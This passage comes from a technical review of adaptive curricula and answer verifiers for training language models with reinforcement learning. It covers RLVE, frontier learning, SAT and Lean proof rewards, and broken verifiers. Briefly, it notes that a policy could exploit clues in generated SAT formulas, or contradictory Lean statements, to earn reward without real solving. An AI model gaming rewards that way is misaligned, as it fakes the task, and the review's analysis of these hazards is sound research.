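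This static range was a weak baseline, though. More than a third of its problems came from levels 13 to 20, which no environment reached in the adaptive runs. The test problems came from levels 0 to 4, and three quarters of the static training problems were harder than that. A static range of 0 to 4 would have been a much stronger baseline, at least over 400 steps. The experiment shows that a wide range is no substitute for adapting each environment separately, but it doesn't show how much the adaptive rule gains over a modest static range chosen with a little care.

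### Choosing among a given set of levels

RLVE's rule works only if someone has already ordered the problems by difficulty. Many problem generators have several settings and no obvious order of difficulty. In Countdown, where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, a designer can change the number and size of the given numbers, the size of the target and the allowed operations. Five small numbers with a large target may be harder or easier than four large numbers with a small one, and the answer may depend on the policy. In such cases, a training method can treat every combination of settings as a separate, unordered level and find out by trial which levels are currently worth practising.

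This idea comes from training agents to play games. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) used games whose levels a program generates. Its method keeps a list of the levels the agent has played and decides before each game whether to replay one or try a new one. It prefers to replay levels where the result differed most from the prediction of the agent's value network, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. This network learns to predict failure on levels far beyond the agent and success on levels the agent has mastered, and it is usually right about both. Its large errors occur on levels that the agent has only just begun to solve.

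The scores go out of date as the agent improves, so the method also gives extra weight to levels the agent hasn't replayed for a long time. It significantly improved performance on new levels in 10 of the 16 games in a standard set. The levels it chose became harder as training went on, although it had no information about their difficulty. It can get new levels from the generator, but it can't make the generator produce one that is slightly harder than a level the agent has just learned.

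*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models. Its method, SEC, divides training problems into categories, such as difficulty levels or puzzle types. For each category, it keeps a running average of the size of the advantages that GRPO computes in that category, and it draws more problems from categories with higher averages. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average size of an advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)). Like learnability, this is highest at a solve rate of one half, but it falls more gently, from 1 to 0.6 at solve rates of 10% and 90%. SEC needs no extra rollouts, because GRPO computes the advantages anyway.

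Chen and colleagues trained models on the three easiest levels of three kinds of puzzle and tested them on the hardest. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SEC beat a random mix of levels on all three: 54% against 48% on Countdown, 35% against 29% on zebra logic puzzles, and 38% against 31% on a pattern-finding task. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it was ahead only on the zebra puzzles. A fixed schedule that ran from the easiest problems to the hardest helped the smaller model on two of the tasks, but on Countdown it scored 32%, far below the random mix.

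Chen and colleagues also trained the smaller model on all three puzzles together, with one category for each of the nine combinations of puzzle and level. Under the random mix, accuracy on the hardest Countdown problems rose at first and then collapsed midway through training, while under SEC it stayed stable. RLVE's one-way rule cannot correct this kind of skill loss during mixed training. SEC can respond to it, because the advantages in a category grow when the policy starts making mistakes there again. But SEC can only choose among the categories it starts with, so once the policy has mastered all of them, every score falls to zero and no harder category is available.

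A third method, *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), can enlarge its own set of problems. It trains a model to enter machine-learning competitions, where each attempt involves writing a program and running it for minutes or hours. To get more out of each run, it turns the outcome into a new task. If the program crashed, the task is to debug it, and if it worked, the task is to improve its score. The method chooses among these tasks by multiplying the standard deviation of the rewards by the distance between the mean reward and a perfect score. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is √(p(1 − p)) × (1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest at p = 0.25.

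The trained model won a medal in 52% of 22 test competitions, compared with 27% before training and 35% after ordinary GRPO. The rate was 45% without the growing set of tasks and 43% without the scoring rule. The full method's result varied by nearly nine points between repeated evaluations, so these differences only suggest that each component helps. The method also relies on tasks that an agent can continue from the middle, so it would not suit a dice problem with one numerical answer.

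### Searching for new levels

Frontier learning, which Faro and colleagues published in September 2026, creates new levels by changing the settings of old ones. It keeps a list of up to 100 levels, called a buffer, and starts with eight that it spreads evenly over the range of each setting. Every training step then goes as follows:

1. The method draws four levels from the buffer, favouring those with a high priority. A level's priority is its average regret over the last 16 problems (the share of attempts that failed on problems the policy solved at least once), plus 0.05 for every step since the method last used it.
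2. Each of the four has a 30% chance of giving way to a completely random level. This is exploration.
3. Each level that remains may undergo mutation, in which the method changes one of its settings at random. The chance of this is 40% if the policy solves between 5% and 95% of the level's problems, 25% if it solves more, and 2% if it solves fewer. The mutated level takes the original's place in the batch.
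4. The generator produces 16 problems from each of the four levels, and the policy makes eight rollouts on each problem. GRPO updates the policy, and the method uses the same rollouts to update the regret of each level.

New levels join the buffer immediately. When the buffer is full, the level with the lowest priority drops out, usually one the method has just tried and found useless. Suppose the policy in DICE now solves about a third of the problems with three twelve-sided dice. That level has a high regret, so the method draws it often, and eventually a mutation adds a fourth die. If the policy solves a few of the new problems, the new level also gets a high regret, and the method can mutate it in turn. If the policy solves none, the regret is zero and the level soon leaves the buffer.

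The method doesn't control whether a mutation makes a level harder or easier, and uses regret afterwards to sort the levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) described an earlier method for training game-playing agents that also made small changes to levels with high regret. That method first tested each new level on the agent and kept it only if the regret was high enough. Frontier learning trains on new levels immediately, so it needs no separate rollouts to test them.

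The bonus for idle levels is large. With eight rollouts, regret can't exceed 0.875, so a level that has been idle for 18 steps outranks even the level with the highest regret from the current step. Getting through a full buffer at four draws per step takes at least 25 steps, so idle time would often affect the ranking more than regret. When Faro and colleagues removed the bonus on Countdown, accuracy hardly changed (38.8% against 39.2%), but that run lasted only 200 steps.

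### What made the difference on DICE

Frontier learning scored 71.8% on DICE after 500 training steps, compared with 33.3% for SEC, the best of the other methods. The other methods improved for the first 100 to 200 steps and then levelled off. The test had 16 levels, one for each combination of two to five dice and 8, 10, 16 or 20 sides, and Faro and colleagues kept those exact combinations out of training.

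The fixed-buffer methods probably scored so close together partly because their rankings were so similar. AceGRPO's score peaks at almost the same solve rate as regret with eight rollouts, and the two methods reached 33.2% and 31.2%, respectively. SEC may also have lost its preference for a solve rate of one half in this experiment. Faro and colleagues use the mean absolute deviation, which gives every mixed group the same average advantage. If their version of SEC uses those advantages, its score is the share of mixed groups.

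These runs also don't fully test the original methods, because the version of prioritized level replay used only its starting levels and the other version used only AceGRPO's scoring rule.

Faro and colleagues removed parts of frontier learning one by one to find out which mattered. All six versions below could add new levels to the buffer.

| How the method draws levels | Exploration | Mutation | Accuracy |
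|---|---|---|---|
| At random | yes | no | 30.8% |
| At random | no | yes | 47.1% |
| At random | yes | yes | 36.9% |
| By regret | yes | no | 33.5% |
| By regret | no | yes | 62.5% |
| By regret | yes | yes | 71.8% |

Mutation made the largest difference. Adding it to regret and exploration raised accuracy by 38 points, while adding exploration to regret and mutation raised it by 9, not much more than the variation between runs. Drawing new levels at random barely helped on its own, even when the method could replay the best ones. Most random combinations of settings are either too easy or far too hard, whereas a small change to a level the policy sometimes solves often produces another it can sometimes solve.

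Regret matters because it determines which levels are mutated. When the method drew levels at random, exploration lowered the average from 47.1% to 36.9%, probably because random levels filled the buffer and many mutations started from them. The versions that drew at random also used the same mutation chance for every level, so comparing them with regret-based drawing doesn't fully isolate the effect of how levels were drawn. The 47.1% is also uncertain, with a spread of almost 11 points between runs.

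Neither longer training nor poorly chosen learning rates for the baselines explains the overall gain. Frontier learning took 27.8 hours on DICE, compared with 18.7 for prioritized level replay, largely because harder problems led the policy to write longer answers, but it had already reached 68.0% after 18.7 hours. Faro and colleagues also tried six learning rates for SEC and for random sampling from the starting levels, and neither method got above about 35%.

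A stronger objection is that the comparison did not include a simple staircase like RLVE's. DICE has only two main settings, the number of dice and the number of sides, and raising either generally makes a problem harder, so it would have been easy to order the levels and move up at 90% accuracy. The experiment shows that adding new levels near the frontier is much better than staying with the starting levels, but RLVE's rule also adds levels near the frontier. It is still unknown whether searching through the settings beats a staircase, and on which tasks.

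### Hard levels that stayed hard

The other long run gave a similar result on a different model, Olmo3-7B-Instruct, which learned to find the largest connected group of marked cells in a grid. After 500 steps, frontier learning reached 73.7%, against 52.0% for the next best method. On the hardest grids, it reached 47.2%, and no other method got above 18.2%.

On three tasks that ran for only 200 steps, the gains were smaller and came mostly from easy and medium levels:

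| Task | Frontier learning | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 50.9% | 44.7% |
| Sokoban | 45.2% | 41.1% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 34.7% | 31.0% |

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. Frontier learning gained most on the easier puzzles, and the advanced ones, with four or six boxes and up to 80 moves, remained largely unproductive. In decimal arithmetic, all the methods scored about the same on the hard problems, which combine 10 to 18 numbers with up to 18 decimal places. On both tasks, frontier learning's lead in the overall score was about the size of the variation between runs.

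Faro and colleagues say this happens because the method concentrates on levels where the policy can improve now and reaches harder ones later. The DICE results fit that explanation, because the gains kept growing after step 200. But Faro and colleagues didn't extend the Sokoban and decimal runs, so nobody has shown that the hard levels of those tasks would eventually become learnable.

For Sokoban, more training may not be enough. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and they averaged 3,529 under frontier learning and even more under the other methods. Many answers must have approached or reached the limit, and longer puzzles need more room for reasoning. Decimal arithmetic doesn't have this problem, since answers there averaged 758 tokens out of a possible 2,048. The policy more likely made at least one mistake in almost every long calculation. With a right-or-wrong reward, such an answer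 gets no reward however many steps are correct, so the regret on those levels stays near zero and the method moves to other levels.

Frontier learning also needs to know the largest value each setting can take, so that it can draw random levels with equal chances and spread the first eight levels evenly. Its users therefore have to decide in advance how hard the hardest problems can be, while RLVE's levels have no such limit.

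## What unbounded difficulty means in practice

RLVE's difficulty level has no maximum, so its sorting environment can generate a problem at level 1,000. That problem doesn't necessarily require more ability than one at level 10. Higher levels may only make a task longer, and some tasks get easier.

### Each level contains the one below

Zeng and colleagues try to keep higher levels from being easier by designing each environment so that being able to solve a harder problem implies being able to solve the easier ones. In sorting, for example, a method that works only on lists of N + 1 numbers can also sort a list of N. Add a number smaller than all the others, sort the longer list and delete the first entry. For integration, the level sets the number of nodes in the function's expression tree, which are its operations, constants and variables. The function f + 1 has two more nodes than f,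 and anyone who can integrate it can integrate f by subtracting x from the result.

This rule orders the levels but doesn't measure the gaps between them. It also applies to specially built problems, whereas the generator draws random ones. The sorting argument turns a short list into a longer one that begins with its smallest number, and only one random list in N + 1 begins this way. This hardly matters for sorting, because all random lists of the same length are about equally hard, but it matters more for integration, where a function with twice as many nodes may just be a longer sum of easy terms.

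### Sorting at level 100

If the policy misplaces each number independently with a small probability e, it sorts N numbers perfectly with probability (1 − e)^N. RLVE requires this probability to reach 90% before raising the level, so e can be at most 1 − 0.9^(1/N), or roughly 0.105/N.

| Level | Numbers to sort | Allowed error per number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 50 | about 350 | 0.03% |
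| 100 | about 41,000 | 0.00025% |

Each level makes the list 10% longer and cuts the allowed error by about 9%. The basic step, comparing two numbers, is the same at level 100 as at level 0, so the higher levels train the model to stay accurate over longer lists.

Training on longer lists can still teach useful habits. A policy that sorts eight numbers without an explicit procedure will fail on 350, so it has to adopt one and keep track of its place. It also benefits from checking its work, since a second pass that caught nine errors in ten would cut the error rate tenfold, enough to advance 24 levels. These habits could carry over to other long tasks, which need the same low error rate.

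The longest answer a model can write limits how far the difficulty can rise. Zeng and colleagues allowed their 7-billion-parameter model 8,192 tokens per answer and their 1.5-billion-parameter models 24,576. If a number and the space after it take two tokens, 8,192 tokens hold 4,096 numbers, which is enough for level 75 if the model writes no reasoning. A model that sorts by merging and rewrites the whole list on each pass runs out of tokens after level 51. Tripling the limit to 24,576 tokens adds about a dozen levels without reasoning and ten with merging.

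None of the 256 environments in the joint runs got past level 12 in 400 steps, so sorting stayed far below the limit on answer length. Sudoku would reach that limit at a much lower level. Level d allows boxes of up to d + 2 cells on each side, so the largest grid has (d + 2)^4 cells, which is 16 at level 0, 81 at level 1 and 4,096 at level 6. At the same two tokens per cell, the answer to the largest level 6 grid would fill all 8,192 tokens.

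### Kinds of difficulty

Length is only one way for a problem to be hard, and a generator's settings control some kinds of difficulty better than others.

| Kind of difficulty | Example | Can a setting raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Sorting a longer list | Yes, until the answer no longer fits |
| Search | Filling a Sudoku grid where many cells have several candidates | Yes, if the larger problems stay hard |
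| Interacting constraints | Seating guests who each have several demands | Yes, up to a point, after which more constraints make the answer obvious |
| Dependence between steps | Finding a file whose location is written in another file | Yes, by lengthening the chain |
| Need for a new idea | A competition problem that requires a trick | Only by making the trick necessary |

In one of RLVE's environments, adapted from a Chinese programming olympiad, the policy must count certain orderings of the numbers 1 to N. An ordering counts if it comes after a given ordering in dictionary order and if bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, can sort it with the fewest swaps a certain formula allows. At level 0, N is 3, and the policy can write out all six orderings. At level 10, N is 13 and there are more than six billion, so the policy needs a better method than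 listing them.

Listing therefore stops working after a few levels, and the policy needs to recognize that the qualifying orderings are exactly those in which no three numbers appear in descending order. A known formula counts these, with some adjustment for the dictionary condition. Once the policy uses this method, further levels add only longer arithmetic.

So an environment like this contains a fixed set of ideas, however high its level goes, and a steady supply of new ideas has to come from new environments. The solve rate may also drop sharply at the level where an idea becomes necessary. For example, the number of qualifying orderings grows from 42 to 132 to 429 as N goes from 5 to 7, and a policy that can only list them may fall from a high solve rate to almost nothing within two levels.

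### Random problems from hard families

Search problems look like the best candidate for difficulty that grows without limit. Many of RLVE's environments are NP-complete problems, for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution but no known method quickly finds one in every case. But a generator produces random cases, and most of those may be easy.

In RLVE's Hamiltonian path environment, for example, the policy gets a set of points with one-way connections between some of them and must find a route that visits each point exactly once. At difficulty d, the generator guarantees a solution by laying down a random route through all d + 3 points and then adding random connections.

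Vandegriend and Culberson (2011), in *The Gn,m Phase Transition is Not Hard for the Hamiltonian Cycle Problem*, studied a closely related problem where connections run both ways and the route must return to its start. Their search program easily solved all the random graphs they tried with 100 to 1,500 points, including those with the number of connections at which earlier researchers had expected hard cases. They also cite a 1994 proof that a fast algorithm almost always succeeds on graphs made by hiding a route and adding random connections, which is nearly how RLVE generates its graphs. Vandegriend and Culberson did build some hard graphs, but a generator has to be designed to produce them.

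An instance is hard only relative to some method of solving it. A graph that is trivial for a program taking thousands of steps may still be too hard for a policy that has to write out every step. For the policy, much of the extra difficulty of a larger random graph comes from having to write more steps.

Boolean satisfiability is the best-studied case. The task is to assign true or false to each variable in a formula so that every clause holds, where a clause is a condition such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". When each clause mentions three variables, the difficulty of a random formula depends largely on the ratio of clauses to variables. Formulas with a low ratio have many solutions, while a high ratio soon leads to a contradiction. The hard formulas lie in between, around 4.27 clauses per variable, where a random formula is equally likely to have a solution or not.

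*Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) notes that this hard band narrows as formulas grow. A generator that adds variables without keeping the ratio near the band will therefore produce bigger formulas that are mostly easy.

The band is hard for language models too. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested models from early 2025 on formulas with up to ten variables, some rewritten as puzzles about ordering food for people with different tastes. Accuracy was high on either side of the band and fell to about 10% inside it for every model except DeepSeek-R1. R1 did better inside the band than the others did outside it, and its written reasoning resembled a systematic search that backs out of dead ends. This is some evidence that training for reasoning improves search.

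Choosing an assignment and keeping only the clauses it satisfies guarantees that a formula has a solution, but it also leaves clues to that solution. For any three variables there are eight possible clauses, and the chosen assignment violates exactly one. In the other seven, each variable appears four times in the form that matches the assignment and three times in the opposite form. Counting how often a variable appears plain and how often negated therefore gives a clue to its value, and the clue gets stronger as clauses are added. A policy could learn to use these counts instead of searching for a solution.

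*Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* describes a way to choose clauses that removes the pull toward the hidden solution. These formulas were as hard for standard solving programs as random formulas with no hidden solution, and much harder than those made in the obvious way. So search difficulty can keep growing, but only if the designer knows which kinds of problems are hard.

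### Training on satisfiability

*SATURN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on satisfiability problems. Its generator first picks a solution, then builds a formula that the solution satisfies. The training loop tests the model on 40 new formulas. If the model solves enough of them, the loop adds one or two clauses to later formulas. Otherwise, it trains the model with GRPO on batches of 250 formulas until the model solves enough.

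The problems were small. Their larger model, with 7 billion parameters, started on formulas with 5 variables and 13 clauses and moved on to 15 clauses. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, and by my count of the clauses their generator can draw, five or six of them satisfy a typical 13-clause formula.

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started on formulas with five clauses, where a random guess succeeds about half the time. It solved 36.7% of them before training, so its failures probably came more from unfinished answers and bookkeeping errors than from difficulty with the search. After two rounds of training, it solved 70.3%.

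Both models also improved on ten harder settings they had not trained on, with up to 8 variables and 40 clauses. The larger model's average rose from 15.4% to 38.1%, but it reached only 8.6% on the hardest setting, with 7 variables and 40 clauses.

Liu and colleagues use their own difficulty measure, which rises steadily with the number of clauses and has no peak near the hard band. They argue that the band reflects how solving programs work and hardly shows up in step-by-step reasoning. Hazra and colleagues' results are evidence against this. The measure fits reasonably well at this size, but in large formulas with a hidden solution, extra clauses eventually make the solution easier to find, so the measure would rate the easiest problems as the hardest.

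Scores on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks also rose, by an average of 4.9 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. A third round of training lowered the smaller model's average from 48.2 to 46.9 and raised the larger one's from 63.4 to 64.8. Liu and colleagues call this a plateau and suggest several causes, including that the reasoning a formula requires grows exponentially with its difficulty. If a policy tries every assignment, each new variable doubles the work, so tripling the answer limit allows fewer than two more variables. Search therefore reaches the limit much sooner than sorting, unless the policy learns to rule out many assignments at once. This pressure to find shortcuts is a reason to prefer search tasks to tasks that only get longer.

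### Longer chains for agents

For agents, which are models that work through many turns with tools such as file readers and command lines, a designer can add difficulty by making each step depend on earlier ones. Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, do this to existing benchmark tasks. They leave the goal, the facts and the scoring alone and change what the agent must do to reach the information:

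1. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, inspects the task's environment and plans changes from a fixed library. On one benchmark the library has 17 kinds of change, such as splitting a file into pieces or requiring the agent to prepare an export before it can read a record.
2. A program applies the plan and links the changes, so that one step needs the result of another.
3. A checker repeats the construction and confirms that an agent can still recover all the original information. This guards against tasks that are hard only because they are broken.
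4. If the new version passes, it becomes the starting point for the next round, up to ten rounds in all. The process stops early if a test model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fails three attempts out of three.

One task asks for a report that reconciles customer, bank and invoice records. In the original version, the agent opens three files. After three rounds of scaling, it has to look up links, prepare exports, recover an archive and rebuild an index before it can read the same records. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 3 tool calls on the original and scored 0.98 out of 1. On the scaled version it made 171 and scored zero, because it reached the limit of 50 turns while still gathering the records.

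Success fell for all six models that Jing and colleagues tested, on all three benchmarks. Three of the models are shown here, with the percentage of tasks completed before and after scaling:

| Model | Claw-Eval-Live (workplace tasks) | Workspace-Bench-Lite (file tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.67 → 28.57 | 70.00 → 51.00 | 89.89 → 47.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.71 → 26.67 | 61.00 → 49.00 | 88.76 → 44.94 |
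| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.86 → 5.71 | 63.00 → 46.00 | 91.01 → 43.82 |

DeepSeek's results fall partly because the process keeps making a task harder until that model fails. The stopping rule doesn't depend on the other models, so their results are better evidence that the tasks became harder in general.

Dependencies between steps matter more than the number of changes. On 15 of the workplace tasks, Jing and colleagues removed these dependencies and the preparation work they required, and DeepSeek's success rate rose from 0% to 100%. When they instead applied each change separately to the original task, DeepSeek succeeded on 93.3%.

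It is less clear that the scaled tasks need more ability. Jing and colleagues add work before the core task but leave the core task unchanged. All 15 of DeepSeek's failed runs used up their 50 turns, and nobody tested whether it would have finished with 200. Scaling also stopped after three or fewer of the ten rounds for 87 of the 105 workplace tasks, and only one task reached the tenth. These experiments mostly show that models with a fixed number of turns run out of them. However, real workplaces do have awkward systems, and getting through them efficiently is a skill.

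The training results suggest that the skill is useful. Jing and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash work through a separate set of training tasks and fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on 8,428 records of its work. They trained one version of each model on records of the original tasks and another on records of the scaled ones. On the unscaled benchmarks, the models trained on scaled tasks did better in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 14.6 points. The largest model completed 38.2% of the command-line tasks after training on scaled tasks, compared with 23.6% after training on the original ones and 13.5% before any fine-tuning.

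Both versions were trained on the same number of records, but scaled tasks take many more steps, so the records were probably longer and some of the gain may come from the extra text. The models also learned by imitating a stronger model, not from their own attempts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would work on such tasks, where a policy that always runs out of turns gets no useful signal.

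### Tasks with no best answer

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to choose tasks in which a better answer is always possible. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, which generates such tasks. An agent must improve part of a machine-learning method, such as the rule that measures a network's errors during training. The agent can experiment on some datasets, and DiscoGen then scores its method on others it has not seen.

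Each task is defined by a few settings: one of 14 research areas, the parts of the method that the agent may change, the datasets, the starting code and what counts as better (a higher score, less energy or less time). Combining these settings gives about 99 billion tasks, but that total is a poor measure of variety because 98% of the tasks come from one area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which has 17 datasets to combine. The median area has about 60,000 tasks.

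Some settings change the difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a working solution in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one part of the method and 40.5% when it had to write every part. It also did better when it started from working code (92.4%) than from empty files (75.4%). But no area has more than seven parts to rewrite, so these settings soon reach their maximum. Many of the failures also came from ordinary programming mistakes, such as syntax errors.

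The score is the open-ended part of DiscoGen. All correct answers to a sorting task earn the same reward, but two working algorithms in DiscoGen will almost always score differently, so attempts at a task can keep earning different scores even if its settings never change. The three models Goldie and colleagues tested were far from exhausting this signal, since none consistently beat the standard methods that the tasks start from. Eventually the differences may shrink until they mostly reflect chance, because training the same network twice also gives slightly different scores.

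So far, Goldie and colleagues have used DiscoGen only to improve an agent's instructions. Another model rewrote them 30 times in response to the agent's results. Instructions refined on 30 different tasks led to better algorithms than instructions refined for 30 rounds on one task. In research areas left out of this process, the advantage was smaller and within the margin of error. Goldie and colleagues also propose using the tasks for reinforcement learning, including methods that pick tasks at the edge of an agent's ability. However, scoring each attempt requires training several neural networks.

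## Checking answers to problems that are hard to solve

Most adaptive environments need a check that takes far less compute than DiscoGen's, because a single training step can involve thousands of rollouts. The check also has to keep working at difficulty levels where the policy rarely succeeds. Zeng and colleagues built RLVE's verifiers around the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. RLVE's environments can also run programs, which the policy cannot do.

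### Marking without solving

For sorting, the environment checks answers by running a sorting program that the policy may not use. Environments adapted from programming competitions can likewise run a program that solves the original problem. Because the environment has to solve the problem itself, this method only works for problems that a known program solves quickly.

Sudoku puzzles can be generated and checked without a solver. The generator fills in a complete grid and then blanks some of the cells, so every puzzle has a solution. The remaining numbers may allow several solutions, so the verifier checks that each row, column and box contains every number once, rather than comparing the answer with the original grid. It also has to check that the policy kept the given numbers, or one memorized grid would pass for every puzzle of that size.

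The Hamiltonian path generator also works backwards, starting from a hidden route. Twenty points can be visited in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but checking a proposed route takes 19 look-ups, one per connection, and a test that no point appears twice.

For integration, the generator picks a function, such as x·sin x, differentiates it, and asks the policy to integrate the result, sin x + x·cos x. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules, unlike integration, so the environment does only the easier operation. Zeng and colleagues' verifier compares the policy's answer with the original function. It has to allow for an added constant, since x·sin x + 7 is also correct. Differentiating the policy's answer and comparing the result with the function in the question would avoid this problem. Correct answers can also take different forms, but a program can check whether two formulas agree at a few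 random points.

### Policies that can run code

RLVE's policy writes only text. Many language models now work with a command line, and a policy with code tools can sort a list of any length with one instruction. The verifier still works, but raising the difficulty level barely makes the task harder. Other environments also lose most of their difficulty. For example, an ordinary search program easily finds routes through large random graphs.

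*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on its open models, suggests which kinds of tasks stay hard. The team built 9,220 science tasks for agents that can run code, drawing on Stack Exchange questions and research papers. Agents solved tasks that needed only a closed formula, a single library call, a small search or a textbook algorithm on small inputs. They failed on tasks that combined several concepts, depended on an edge case that the obvious method gets wrong, or needed a large structured output.

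The team therefore looked for problems that are hard because of the science, not the programming. Most of these features are hard to turn into a setting that a generator can raise. A trainer can avoid the problem by withholding the tools, as RLVE does, but then the policy trains under conditions that may differ from those in use.

### Proof checkers

Formal mathematics provides the strongest form of checking. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a precise language. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that each theorem in Lean is a type, roughly a specification of what would count as a proof, and a proof is an object that meets that specification. A small program called the kernel checks that it does. People usually write proofs with tactics, which are commands for steps such as simplifying an expression or applying an earlier result,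 and Lean turns these into the detailed proof that the kernel checks.

*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) uses Lean's proof check directly as a reward. The policy writes several complete proofs of a formal statement, and Lean tries to compile each one. A proof that passes gets a positive reward, and one with a serious error, such as an unproved goal, gets a negative one. GRPO then updates the policy as it would for an arithmetic problem.

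Lean doesn't need a program that can solve the problem, as the sorting environment does, or a solution to start from, as the Sudoku generator does. Its kernel checks a proof of a school exercise the same way it checks a proof of a conjecture that has been open for a century. A longer proof takes longer to check, but how hard the proof was to find doesn't affect the checking time.

A theorem the policy never proves still gives no signal, though. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gets more signal from each attempt by also using Lean's checks of individual tactics. Every token of a proof gets the usual advantage for the outcome, and the first token of each tactic gets an extra one for that tactic. This raised a 7-billion-parameter prover from 55.9% to 57.1% on one test and from 17.2% to 18.6% on another. The gains are small, and the first is not much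 larger than the variation between runs. The experiments also limited Lean to 15 seconds per proof, so a correct proof that takes longer to check would presumably count as a failure.

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, was part of the system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, one network translates ordinary mathematical problems into Lean and another learns to prove them. The second network, which starts as a language model trained on mathematics and code, learns by the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for playing chess and Go. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the proving as a game:

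1. The position is Lean's record of what remains to be proved.
2. A move is a tactic, written as text.
3. Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new position.
4. Each step before the proof is complete costs a point, so a 12-step proof scores better than a 30-step one.

The survey describes the reward more simply, as 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

Lean cannot supply the problems or put them in order of difficulty. AlphaProof uses a network to translate existing problems into formal ones, but the kernel doesn't check the translation. The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* treats writing the statement and proving it as separate tasks.

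Small errors in translating a theorem into Lean can change what has to be proved. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translation that overlooks either rule can turn a hard theorem into a false or trivial one. If a translation contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and a very short proof earns the full reward.

A proof of a mistranslated conjecture is useless to someone who wants to know whether the original is true. Mistranslation usually does less harm in training, because proving a slightly different theorem is still practice. False statements waste rollouts unless the trainer also rewards disproving them. Contradictory statements are worse, because with enough of them the policy may learn to look for contradictions instead of proofs.

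### Hard tasks and broken verifiers

When every rollout on a problem fails, the problem may be too hard or impossible, or the verifier may be rejecting correct answers. The solve rate is zero in all three cases, and the difficulty rules described earlier use little other information. RLVE's range stops rising, while SCALER and frontier learning move on to other problems, which saves rollouts, but under all of these rules the developer gets no warning that the problem or the verifier is broken.

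*K2-Horizon* describes how such faults arise. A coding agent wrote each task together with a reference solution and a verifier. The usual test of a new task is whether the verifier accepts the reference solution, but this test can miss an error if both derive the answer in the same way. If both use the same wrong formula, the reference solution passes and every correct answer fails. These "concordant" bugs, as the team calls them, were the leading cause of false zeros when an open model made four attempts at each task.

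Two rules guard against errors in the verifier. The reference solution and the verifier may not share any code that derives the answer, and a separate check must put the expected answer back into the original problem. If a task asks for the solution of an equation, the check substitutes that value and tests whether the two sides agree. The team trusts a score on a hard problem only after this check. Like the integration environment, the check relies on answers being easier to verify than to find, but it tests the verifier instead of the policy.

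The team also looks for patterns in the failures. If the model misreads the same clause in all four attempts, the instructions are probably ambiguous. If it gives the same answer every time and the verifier rejects it, the verifier may be at fault. But agreement between attempts doesn't prove that the verifier is wrong. In one materials-science task, the model converted a quantity from GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹ in all four attempts by dividing by 1,000 instead of multiplying. The verifier was right, and the task was hard for that model.

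The independent check is possible only when substituting an answer back into the problem takes little computation. If the answer is the output of a long simulation, for instance, there may be no other way to obtain it.

### Websites with impossible tasks

Impossible tasks can be very common in unchecked environments. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks for an agent to carry out. A program searched for a sequence of actions, up to a set length, that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6% of them. The websites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, missing buttons and prices that differed from page to page.

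Zhang and colleagues then checked and repaired the websites. Ordinary programs tested links and database fields, four GPT-4 agents looked for subtler faults, and a repair step fixed the most important ones first. After three or four rounds, further repairs brought little improvement. The whole process took 18 minutes per website on average. The table compares it with simpler methods:

| Method | Tasks that can be completed | Tasks people completed |
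|---|---|---|
| No checking | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules only | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One GPT-4 check | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full checking and repair | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The repair process is designed to make every task possible to complete, so the first column partly measures whether the process did what it was designed to do. The second column is better evidence that the tasks worked. It also shows that people fared worse with the fixed rules alone than with no checking.

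The repairs helped learning. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, with under 10 million parameters, to choose among the links, buttons and fields on each page. After training on the repaired websites, it completed 58.7% of tasks on websites it hadn't seen. This fell to 38.5% when they left out only the check for impossible tasks, and to 42.6% without partial credit for progress recorded in the website's database. The gains carried over to outside tests such as WebShop, a benchmark of shopping tasks, where the network scored 29.6% after training on unrepaired websites and 43.8% with the full method.

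The most common defects, such as placeholder text, did little harm. Missing buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but lowered the network's success rate much more, so counting defects is a poor way to judge an environment.

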